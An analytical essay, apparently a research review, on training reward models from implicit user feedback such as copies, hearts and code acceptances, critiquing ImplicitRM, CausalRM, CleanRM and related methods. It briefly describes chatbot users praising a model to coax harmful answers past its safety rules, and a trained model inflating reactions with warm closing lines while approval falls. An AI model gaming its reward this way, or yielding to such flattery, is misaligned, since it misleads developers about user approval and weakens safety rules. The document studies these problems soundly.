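Wang and colleagues used three public datasets in which people or AI models scored chatbot answers. They took helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and harmfulness ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split the scores at the median into approval and disapproval, simulated copies, and trained reward models on the copies. They then compared the models' predictions with the true labels using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no more accurate than always predicting the average label.

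| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting silence as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

In the simulation described in the appendix, users always acted if they approved of an answer and acted half the time if they didn't. Wang and colleagues then hid copies at random until only a chosen share of the approved answers still had one, so every approved answer had the same chance of a copy, regardless of its content. The 50% rate for disapproving users made no difference, because they never copy.

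Wang and colleagues argue that ImplicitRM is needed because people copy factual answers much more readily than conversation, but their simulation keeps propensity constant. They attribute ImplicitRM's lead over standard PU methods to those methods' assumption of a uniform propensity. That assumption was correct in the simulation, so the lead must have another cause.

R² also penalizes a model for getting the level wrong, even if its ranking is perfect. Suppose everyone likes half of the answers, nobody likes the rest, and half of the approvers copy. A model that predicts the copying rate gives 50% for the good answers and 0% for the bad ones, which ranks them perfectly but yields an R² of 0.5. If the simplified version of ImplicitRM starts both estimates at the same value, it ends at the square root of the copying rate, which is 71% for the good answers. Its R² is then 0.83, although it has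 learned nothing about the true propensity.

Errors of level may therefore account for much of the naive method's poor performance. These errors get worse as copies get rarer, and the method's results did too. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.10 below ImplicitRM's when 90% of approved answers were copied and about 0.65 below when 10% were.

### Removing parts of the method

Wang and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of ImplicitRM, one of which froze the propensity estimator instead of training it. That version performed worse on all three datasets, and they concluded that propensities differ between answers. But the propensities of approvers didn't differ in their simulation, so the result suggests only that a trained estimate works better than an arbitrary one. They could have tested whether letting propensity vary helps by comparing ImplicitRM with a version that learns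 a single constant.

In the other version, they set the probability that a silent user liked the answer to zero. Every silence then counts fully as disapproval, which makes the preference estimator's loss identical to the naive method's. The two should have performed about equally, but this version scored at least 0.39 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.15 for the naive method and 0.52 for ImplicitRM. Its exact score is unclear because the paper's text and table disagree about which cut-down version got which scores. So about two-thirds or more of the improvement on that dataset came from something other than the correction as the paper describes it. Differences in tuning, or in when training stopped, might explain this.

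### Safer chatbots

Next, Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF copies to train two chatbots, and had another AI model judge whether they answered harmful requests safely. On the HarmBench test, 84% of the first chatbot's answers were judged safe under the naive reward model and 93% under ImplicitRM, while the best competing method reached 91%. On the WildGuardMix test, the naive reward model reached 77%, ImplicitRM 88%, and the best competing method 84%. The second chatbot also improved on every test.

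These gains are hard to attribute to a correction for propensity. The training algorithm, GRPO, normally measures each answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so multiplying every reward by a constant has no effect. When propensity is constant, a well-fitted naive model differs from a well-fitted model of approval only by a constant factor. The gains more likely come from differences in how closely each network fitted the data.

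These tests also provide little evidence about learning from real copies. "Approval" in this dataset meant that an annotator had rated an answer as less harmful. One of the paper's examples is a request for help getting malicious software past antivirus programs. A user asking for that would be more likely to copy the instructions than a refusal, so a perfect correction for propensity could make a chatbot trained on real copies less safe.

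### Could it work anyway?

A method without a guarantee can still give good answers in practice if its built-in tendencies happen to suit the data. Here, one source of such tendencies may be the language model that summarizes each answer. By default, Wang and colleagues used one that was already a reward model, so its summaries probably made good answers easy to recognize. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gains were also large with general-purpose language models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.48 to 0.75. Good summaries also don't determine which network learns approval, because both networks read them.

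Early stopping could also help. Wang and colleagues stopped training after 30 passes through the data without improvement, which can keep the estimates closer to their starting values. This is useful if those values imply a sensible split between approval and the propensity to react, but a company with only a log can't confirm that they do. It also has no true labels of approval to check predictions against when it chooses the stopping point or the learning rate. It can check predictions against held-out copies, but that won't distinguish a right split from a wrong one with the same product.

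### CausalRM's error rates and propensities

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method for clicks, copies and upvotes that corrects for two problems. Feedback sometimes misrepresents what the user thought, so CausalRM adjusts the training loss for these errors. Users also respond more often to answers they feel strongly about, so CausalRM reweights each example according to the probability that a user gives feedback on that answer.

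Both corrections need quantities that a log of copies can't supply. If we treat silence as a negative label, the main error is mislabeling approvers who don't copy, which happens at a rate of 1 − e(x). Estimating that rate means estimating e(x), which is the original problem. The log can't supply the probability of giving feedback either, because it doesn't show which users were disposed to act but disliked the answer.

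Thumbs up and thumbs down show which users responded. But as with the weighted thumbs earlier, an estimated probability of responding that depends only on the answer can't fully correct the data when users' decisions to respond also depend on their opinion of the answer.

*CausalRM* reports large improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, but a safety score doesn't test whether the error rates and propensities were right.

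### Adding some true labels

Several of the same researchers later took a different approach in *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They state that error rates which vary between examples are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone", so they set aside 5% of the training data with its true labels.

Let μ(x) be the chance that an approval appears in the log as a negative, and ν(x) the chance that a disapproval appears as a positive. Then

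s(x) = (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)) × a(x) + ν(x).

If disapprovers never react, ν(x) is zero and 1 − μ(x) is the propensity to react. CleanRM's corrected loss then weights each heart exactly as Bekker and colleagues' method does. The new part is how CleanRM estimates e(x).

CleanRM uses a network to estimate error rates for every answer, then uses those rates to convert the recorded labels into estimates of approval. It compares these estimates with the true labels of similar answers by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one collection of points into another with the least total movement. It then adjusts the error rates to reduce that movement. In effect, CleanRM infers the propensity to react by comparing known approval for some answers with the recorded reactions to similar ones.

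This simulation was harder than ImplicitRM's because the error rates varied with the text.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for everything | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best method without true labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Allowing the error rates to vary clearly helped, though the version with one rate also assumed both kinds of error were equally common, which may explain part of its poor performance. The simulated rates depended on another model's prediction of whether the answer was good, and not on anything unrelated to quality, such as whether a message was a farewell.

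The errors were also much rarer than in a log of hearts. Pan and colleagues varied the error rate only up to 20%. If the propensity to tap a heart is 0.25%, the log misses 99.75% of approvals.

To recover users' approval, a company also needs true labels that reflect the opinions of users, including those who would otherwise have stayed silent. Pan and colleagues suggest getting the labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but these would reveal what experts or annotators think of an answer.

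### When most of the labels are wrong

SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), was the strongest method in that comparison that didn't use true labels. It looks for examples whose labels conflict with those of similar answers and leaves some of them out of training. This makes sense when most labels are right. But in a log of hearts, nearly all approvers are silent, so the hearts conflict with the labels of similar answers, and the method might discard the only examples whose meaning is clear.

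SelectiveRM's guarantee reflects this weakness. It says that the model's true loss is at most a measurable discrepancy plus an "irreducible noise barrier", which is the average error rate times the largest possible loss. If 60% of users approve and 0.25% of those react, almost 60% of all users approve but are counted as disapproving because they stay silent. The guarantee then allows a true loss of nearly 60% of the largest possible loss, even if the measurable discrepancy is zero.

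Other recent methods change what counts as a positive or a negative. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning* does not treat silence as dislike, and states that its method is unbiased only if its estimate of the class prior is accurate. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues tailor a chatbot to one user by using that user's data as positives and drawing negatives from everyone else's. They use PU theory to avoid penalizing what the users have in common, which is a different problem from estimating how readily someone reacts.

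*DRIFT* trains on signs of dissatisfaction, such as corrections and repeated requests, because these are much more common than praise. But the rate of complaints still depends on both how dissatisfied people are and how readily they complain. A model trained on it could learn to avoid the kinds of answers that people tend to correct, even if people like those answers.

### How to test these methods

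A better simulation would be an easy first step. HelpSteer includes ratings of verbosity, so researchers could make simulated users who approve of an answer four times as likely to copy it if it is long as if it is short, and check whether ImplicitRM rewards length as if it were quality. They could then build a second set of simulated users who produce the same copying data but have different opinions. No method that uses only the copying data can be right about both sets, so the results would show which kind of user each method's assumptions fit.

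Only data from real users can show whether that assumption is realistic. Wang and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that ImplicitRM enables "cost-effective and scalable alignment from natural user interactions", but they trained their reward models on simulated interactions.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected the kind of data a test would need. They had 59 paid workers question chatbots about topics of their choice, and recorded the workers' mouse movements and, through webcams, their gaze. The workers had to judge the answers before they could ask another question, so the data pair behavior with opinions and include no users who stayed silent. In side-by-side comparisons, a model that used the behavior picked the worker's preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that used only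 the text.

The 64% may be slightly optimistic, because Chang and colleagues chose the most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later held out to test the model. Their model also learned from the workers' stated preferences, whereas ImplicitRM is meant to work without them. People who know they must rate every answer may also read differently from ordinary users.

To test ImplicitRM, a chatbot company could record which answers users copy during normal use, then ask a random sample of users whether they had liked a particular answer. Asking afterwards would keep the question from affecting whether they copied it. Nearly everyone in the sample would have to reply, because otherwise the replies, like the copies, would depend partly on users' propensity to react. With 400 replies about factual answers and 400 about conversational ones, the standard error of each approval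 rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 50% approval from 80%.

The researchers would train ImplicitRM on the copies alone. Before seeing the survey, they would have to fix the learning rate and the stopping rule and specify which network was the reward model. They could then check whether its estimates came closer to the survey results than two simpler estimates, the raw copying rate and the copying rate divided by a single constant. They should also repeat the training from many starting values. If the runs predicted copies equally well but disagreed about approval, the copies alone would not have determined approval.

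## Which of the assumptions can a human-feedback pipeline meet?

None of the usual pipelines meets enough of the assumptions to recover users' approval of each item. Companies can avoid missing responses by paying people to choose between two answers, but those people aren't the users. Hearts, thumbs and copying come from users, but separating approval from the propensity to react also requires an experiment or a survey.

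| Assumption | Paid raters who must choose | Thumbs or hearts | Copying, accepting, editing | Public voting sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant propensity | Yes, everyone answers | No | No | Doubtful |
| Known class prior | Only if raters also score each answer | Only with a survey | Only with a survey | Only with a survey |
| Known functional form | Plausible within one prompt | No | No | Plausible within one prompt |
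| Shadow variable | Not needed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Instrument | Not needed | Yes, with random requests to rate | Partly, with random timing | Yes, with random requests to vote |
| Separable position effects | Yes, with random order | For the button, not the message | For the display, not the content | Yes, with random order |
| Repeated independent reports | Yes, but only about shared quality | No | No | Rarely |

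### Paid raters

If raters have to pick the better of two answers, they react to every pair, so their propensity to react is 100% and doesn't need to be separated from their approval.

One drawback is that the record contains only comparisons. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their hidden scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. Under suitable assumptions, the choices therefore show how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not whether people like either one. We also can't learn from them whether people prefer a chatbot's answers to its farewells, because nobody is asked to compare the two.

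Raters can supply the missing level by scoring each answer separately. In *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model from Cohere, raters gave each answer one to five points before choosing between them. But these scores measure the raters' approval, which may differ from the users'.

A rater has to guess what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real chatbot conversations. An AI model classified only 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest included personal wishes, such as that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and mentioned only later that it should be vegan. A rater who saw only the original request would have had no reason to mark down a recipe with cheese.

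Raters also disagree about what users would like. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had pairs of annotators judge which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. The two annotators agreed 47.4% of the time, and when they disagreed, at least one must have been wrong about the user. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that annotators agreed 40% of the time on a very small set of prompts tailored to particular users, and suggests that the annotators may not share those users' preferences.

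Research on emotions supports the same conclusion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' labels for posts with labels chosen by the people who wrote them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Ties and abstentions

Raters can still stay silent if they are allowed to skip a pair or call it a tie. Annotators in the persona study chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% per pair of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. The median was 21.1% for closely matched models.

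A tie may mean that the rater judged the answers equally good, or that they didn't read them closely enough to decide. Suppose 44 of 100 raters choose answer A, 34 choose answer B and 22 call a tie. A's share is 56% if we drop the ties and 55% if we count each as half a vote, as *Command A* does. But if every rater who called a tie slightly prefers one answer, the share of all raters who prefer A could be anywhere from 44% to 66%.

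Judges also differ in how readily they call a tie. When two AI models judged the same conversations in the persona study, one called a tie on 0.6% of pairs and the other on 7.4%. If the tie option is removed, raters who see no difference may fall back on a habit such as picking the first answer. Randomizing the order stops that habit from favoring either answer, but votes cast out of habit still pull the result toward an even split.

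### Public voting sites

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. But they can leave without voting, and may not resemble ordinary users. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi note that these visitors come to evaluate models. Their conversations are shorter than those in WildChat and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

Letting people judge answers to their own prompts creates another problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their votes may learn that jargon is best for such questions and then favor it when a patient asks one. Assigning prompts to judges at random would prevent this, but the judges would then have to guess what the asker wanted. A pipeline can't fully avoid both problems unless it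 records enough about each user to compare votes from similar users.

### Thumbs and hearts

Constant propensity is least plausible for voluntary feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan cite deployed chatbots in which the response rate was 10 to 30 times as high for some topics as for others. Sharma and colleagues warn that users may be more likely to rate Claude's answers when the answers are notably helpful or bad. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in certain topics and at the ends of conversations. Assumptions about functional form also help little, because reactions are so rare.

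Combining thumbs with other signals doesn't solve this problem, because few users give more than one. Nam and colleagues compared thumbs ratings with the tone of the developer's next message, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative tone. The two signals agreed more often than they would by chance, but 32 cases are far too few for the methods that use several reports. The signals probably aren't independent either, because a developer angry enough to complain in words may also be more likely to press a button than one mildly disappointed.

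### Written feedback

Users give feedback in words more often than with buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. But this feedback is hard to extract automatically. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to sort messages from these conversations into praise, complaints and neither, it was right only 55% of the time.

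Praise can also be misleading. In the Chatbot Arena logs, the prompts that led to praise were lower in quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage more harmful answers. These users may well have approved of the answers, but a developer wouldn't want to train on their approval.

Liu, Zhang and Choi then tested whether complaints help with training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, either from scratch or using the complaint. The researchers trained two small models on each set of answers, with logs from two sources, for a total of four comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test with short questions, the models trained on answers that used the complaints scored higher in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, they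 scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 compared with 51.7. The researchers conclude that user feedback is a noisy learning signal.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the evaluation, which relied on AI judges, is part of the problem. They planted four types of error in 500 answers and asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed the error 77.9% of the time with the complaint and 42.7% without it. For a larger model, the figures were 95.6% and 86.3%. Yet when the larger model fixed the error only with the complaint, an AI judge preferred the corrected version just 54.6% of the time.

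Similar patterns also appeared in real conversations, but that evidence is weaker. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's feedback, which favors a model that has seen the feedback. Human judgments also agreed only modestly with the AI's verdicts on whether a revision had addressed the feedback.

The planted errors show that complaints can help a model repair an answer. But a complaint shows what one dissatisfied user wanted changed, and we still don't know how many of the silent users were satisfied.

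### Copying, accepting and editing

Code editors record whether a programmer accepts each suggestion, usually by pressing Tab. Acceptances are far more common than heart reactions, but they depend heavily on when the suggestion appears. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested three timing policies with nine developers. Acceptance was 4.9% when suggestions appeared immediately, 15.4% after a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay adapted to the developer's recent behavior. The share of suggestions that developers dismissed without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%.

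The timing of suggestions could serve as an instrument if it changed only the propensity to react. In this study, the policies ran one after another instead of being assigned at random. A delay also changes which suggestions people see, because the editor doesn't show one to a programmer who keeps typing. Randomizing the delay would fix only the first problem.

The time of day isn't a good instrument either. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites research suggesting that developers accept code more readily outside working hours. But they may be writing different code in the evening, such as hobby projects, and the suggestions may suit that code better or worse.

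The bigger difficulty is that people accept suggestions they don't approve of. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students an editor that sometimes offered a deliberately misleading line. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the misleading ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some connection was inevitable, since a student who accepts everything also accepts every bad suggestion, but we can learn very little about approval from that student's acceptances. After pressing Tab, students on average left 17.1 suggestions unchanged and immediately edited another 17.7.

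Accepting a suggestion without reading it breaks the assumption that people who disapprove never react. A developer could count only suggestions that users keep unedited, but this would leave out people who liked a suggestion and only changed a variable's name. Accepting, editing and keeping a suggestion can't serve as independent reports either, because nobody can edit or keep a suggestion they haven't accepted.

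Some code editors collect a form of two-sided feedback. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) distinguishes between suggestions that programmers accept, cancel, or ignore by typing on. When both acceptances and cancellations are recorded, a shadow variable could in principle reveal the level of approval. Test results are a candidate because a company can run even the ignored suggestions, but programmers usually decide before running the code, so a hidden fault has little effect on their approval at that moment. Cancellations are also ambiguous, because they include mouse clicks and cursor movements that may have nothing to do with the suggestion.

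### Comparing one person's reactions with each other

Some people tap hearts all the time and others almost never do. Comparing each person's reactions only with their own other reactions removes this difference. Suppose the propensity to react is a person's general habit, hᵢ, multiplied by the pull of the message's wording, w(x). Person i then reacts to message x at the rate

sᵢ(x) = aᵢ(x) × hᵢ × w(x).

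Dividing the rates for two messages cancels the habit:

sᵢ(x₁)/sᵢ(x₂) = [aᵢ(x₁)/aᵢ(x₂)] × [w(x₁)/w(x₂)].

If people who react a lot also receive more farewells than others do, pooling everyone's hearts would make farewells look too popular. Comparing within each person avoids this bias.

Comparing messages within users removes differences in how often each person reacts, but not the effect of a message's wording on reactions. Suppose users approve of answers twice as often as farewells, but are four times as likely to heart a farewell they approve of as an answer they approve of. Each user will then heart farewells at twice the rate of answers, whether they use hearts daily or once a year, so the comparison gives the same wrong ranking.

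The method also relies on the few people who react often. If 0.1% of messages get a heart and everyone reacts at the same rate, someone who has received 200 messages has about an 82% chance of having left no hearts, in which case their record provides nothing to compare.

A paid rater's choice between two answers is also a comparison within one person, so the rater's strictness cancels out, but a bias toward long or cheerful answers does not. *CharacterFlywheel* filtered pairs of answers by how much the two differed in length and emoji count, so that the reward model couldn't rely on either. This works only for features that developers think to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that some features are also hard to separate. Complete answers are rarely short, so few pairs can show whether people value completeness or length.

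### What a developer could add

Randomly asking users to rate an answer would narrow the range of possible approval rates, but estimating a single rate would still require an assumption about how the request affects approvers and disapprovers. Randomizing where the button appears would correct for the effect of its placement, but not for the effect of the message itself on whether users react.

A small survey could estimate the class prior precisely enough to use. Suppose a company asks a random sample of 2,000 users whether they liked the message they just received. All 2,000 answer, and 1,200 are positive. The estimated approval rate is then 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points.

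Missing answers would matter much more than sampling error. If the company had invited 2,500 people to get those 2,000 answers, approval among everyone invited could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. It could pick 100 of the 500 people who didn't answer at random and keep trying until all of them replied. If 40 of them had liked the message, the estimate would be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%,

with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If ten of the 100 never replied, they would stand for only 2% of everyone invited, so the range of possible values would be just two points wide, before sampling error. People who reply a week late may, however, report their approval on reflection instead of in the moment.

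The survey wouldn't reveal approval item by item. Its 2,000 answers, spread over 200 kinds of message, would give ten answers per kind and a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Knowing the class prior doesn't show how approval varies from item to item.

A company that only wanted to know whether people prefer answers or farewells could make better use of the same 2,000 responses. If it asked 1,000 people about answers and 1,000 about farewells, and 80% and 40% approved, the difference would be 40 percentage points with a standard error of two, which would settle the question without any data on hearts.

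The company could then divide the reaction rates in its log by these approval rates to get a propensity for each kind of message. Counting hearts among the survey's respondents wouldn't work, because 800 people who liked an answer would leave about one heart at a propensity of 0.125%. The company could use the propensity for answers to estimate approval of cooking advice and legal advice separately, but only by assuming that people who like either kind are equally likely to react.

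Only some of these additions stay within behavioral data. Random button placement and random timing do, because the only new data is a record of which version each user saw. A request to rate goes further by asking for an opinion, although users answer with the same buttons. The survey, its follow-up and raters' scores all go beyond behavioral data. Of the additions a developer could make to thumbs, hearts or copying, only the survey measures the level of approval without an assumption about who reacts.

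### Why a calibration may not survive training

A propensity measured before training describes the messages the chatbot was sending then. If a company keeps dividing reaction rates by this old estimate, ê(x), the corrected score equals approval multiplied by e(x)/ê(x).

Training can raise this score either by producing messages that people like more or by producing messages that draw reactions more readily than the calibration predicts. It can therefore exploit any error in ê(x), even if the errors averaged out to zero before training.

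Suppose 80% of users approve of a chatbot's answers and the propensity to react is 0.125%, so 0.1% of answers receive hearts. After training, the answers end with a warm closing line. The propensity rises to 0.15%, approval falls to 70%, and 0.105% of answers receive hearts. Under the old calibration, that rate implies 84% approval. The company would conclude that approval had risen four points when it had fallen ten.

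Training can also change when people have a chance to react. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests code and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. The reward was positive for accepted suggestions, negative for rejected ones, and zero for showing nothing. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, programmers accepted only about 1% more in total. Fewer interruptions may well be an improvement, but the two acceptance rates cover different moments, so a propensity measured with the old model may not apply to the new one.

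Models of people's judgments can become outdated even when everyone responds. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices from its latest batch of training data, but only 56% to 58% on three batches from the following months. When annotators were chatting with the characters, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than chance. Training on newer batches restored much of the accuracy.

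A company that trains on reactions would therefore need to repeat its survey after each major update. That is impractical for a model like Cursor's Composer, which Jackson and colleagues can replace every five hours, before most late survey replies would arrive. A company that updates less often could survey users of the old and new versions during the same live test. With 2,000 complete answers for each version, the standard error of the difference in approval would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the company could reliably detect a change of five points regardless of any change in the number of hearts.
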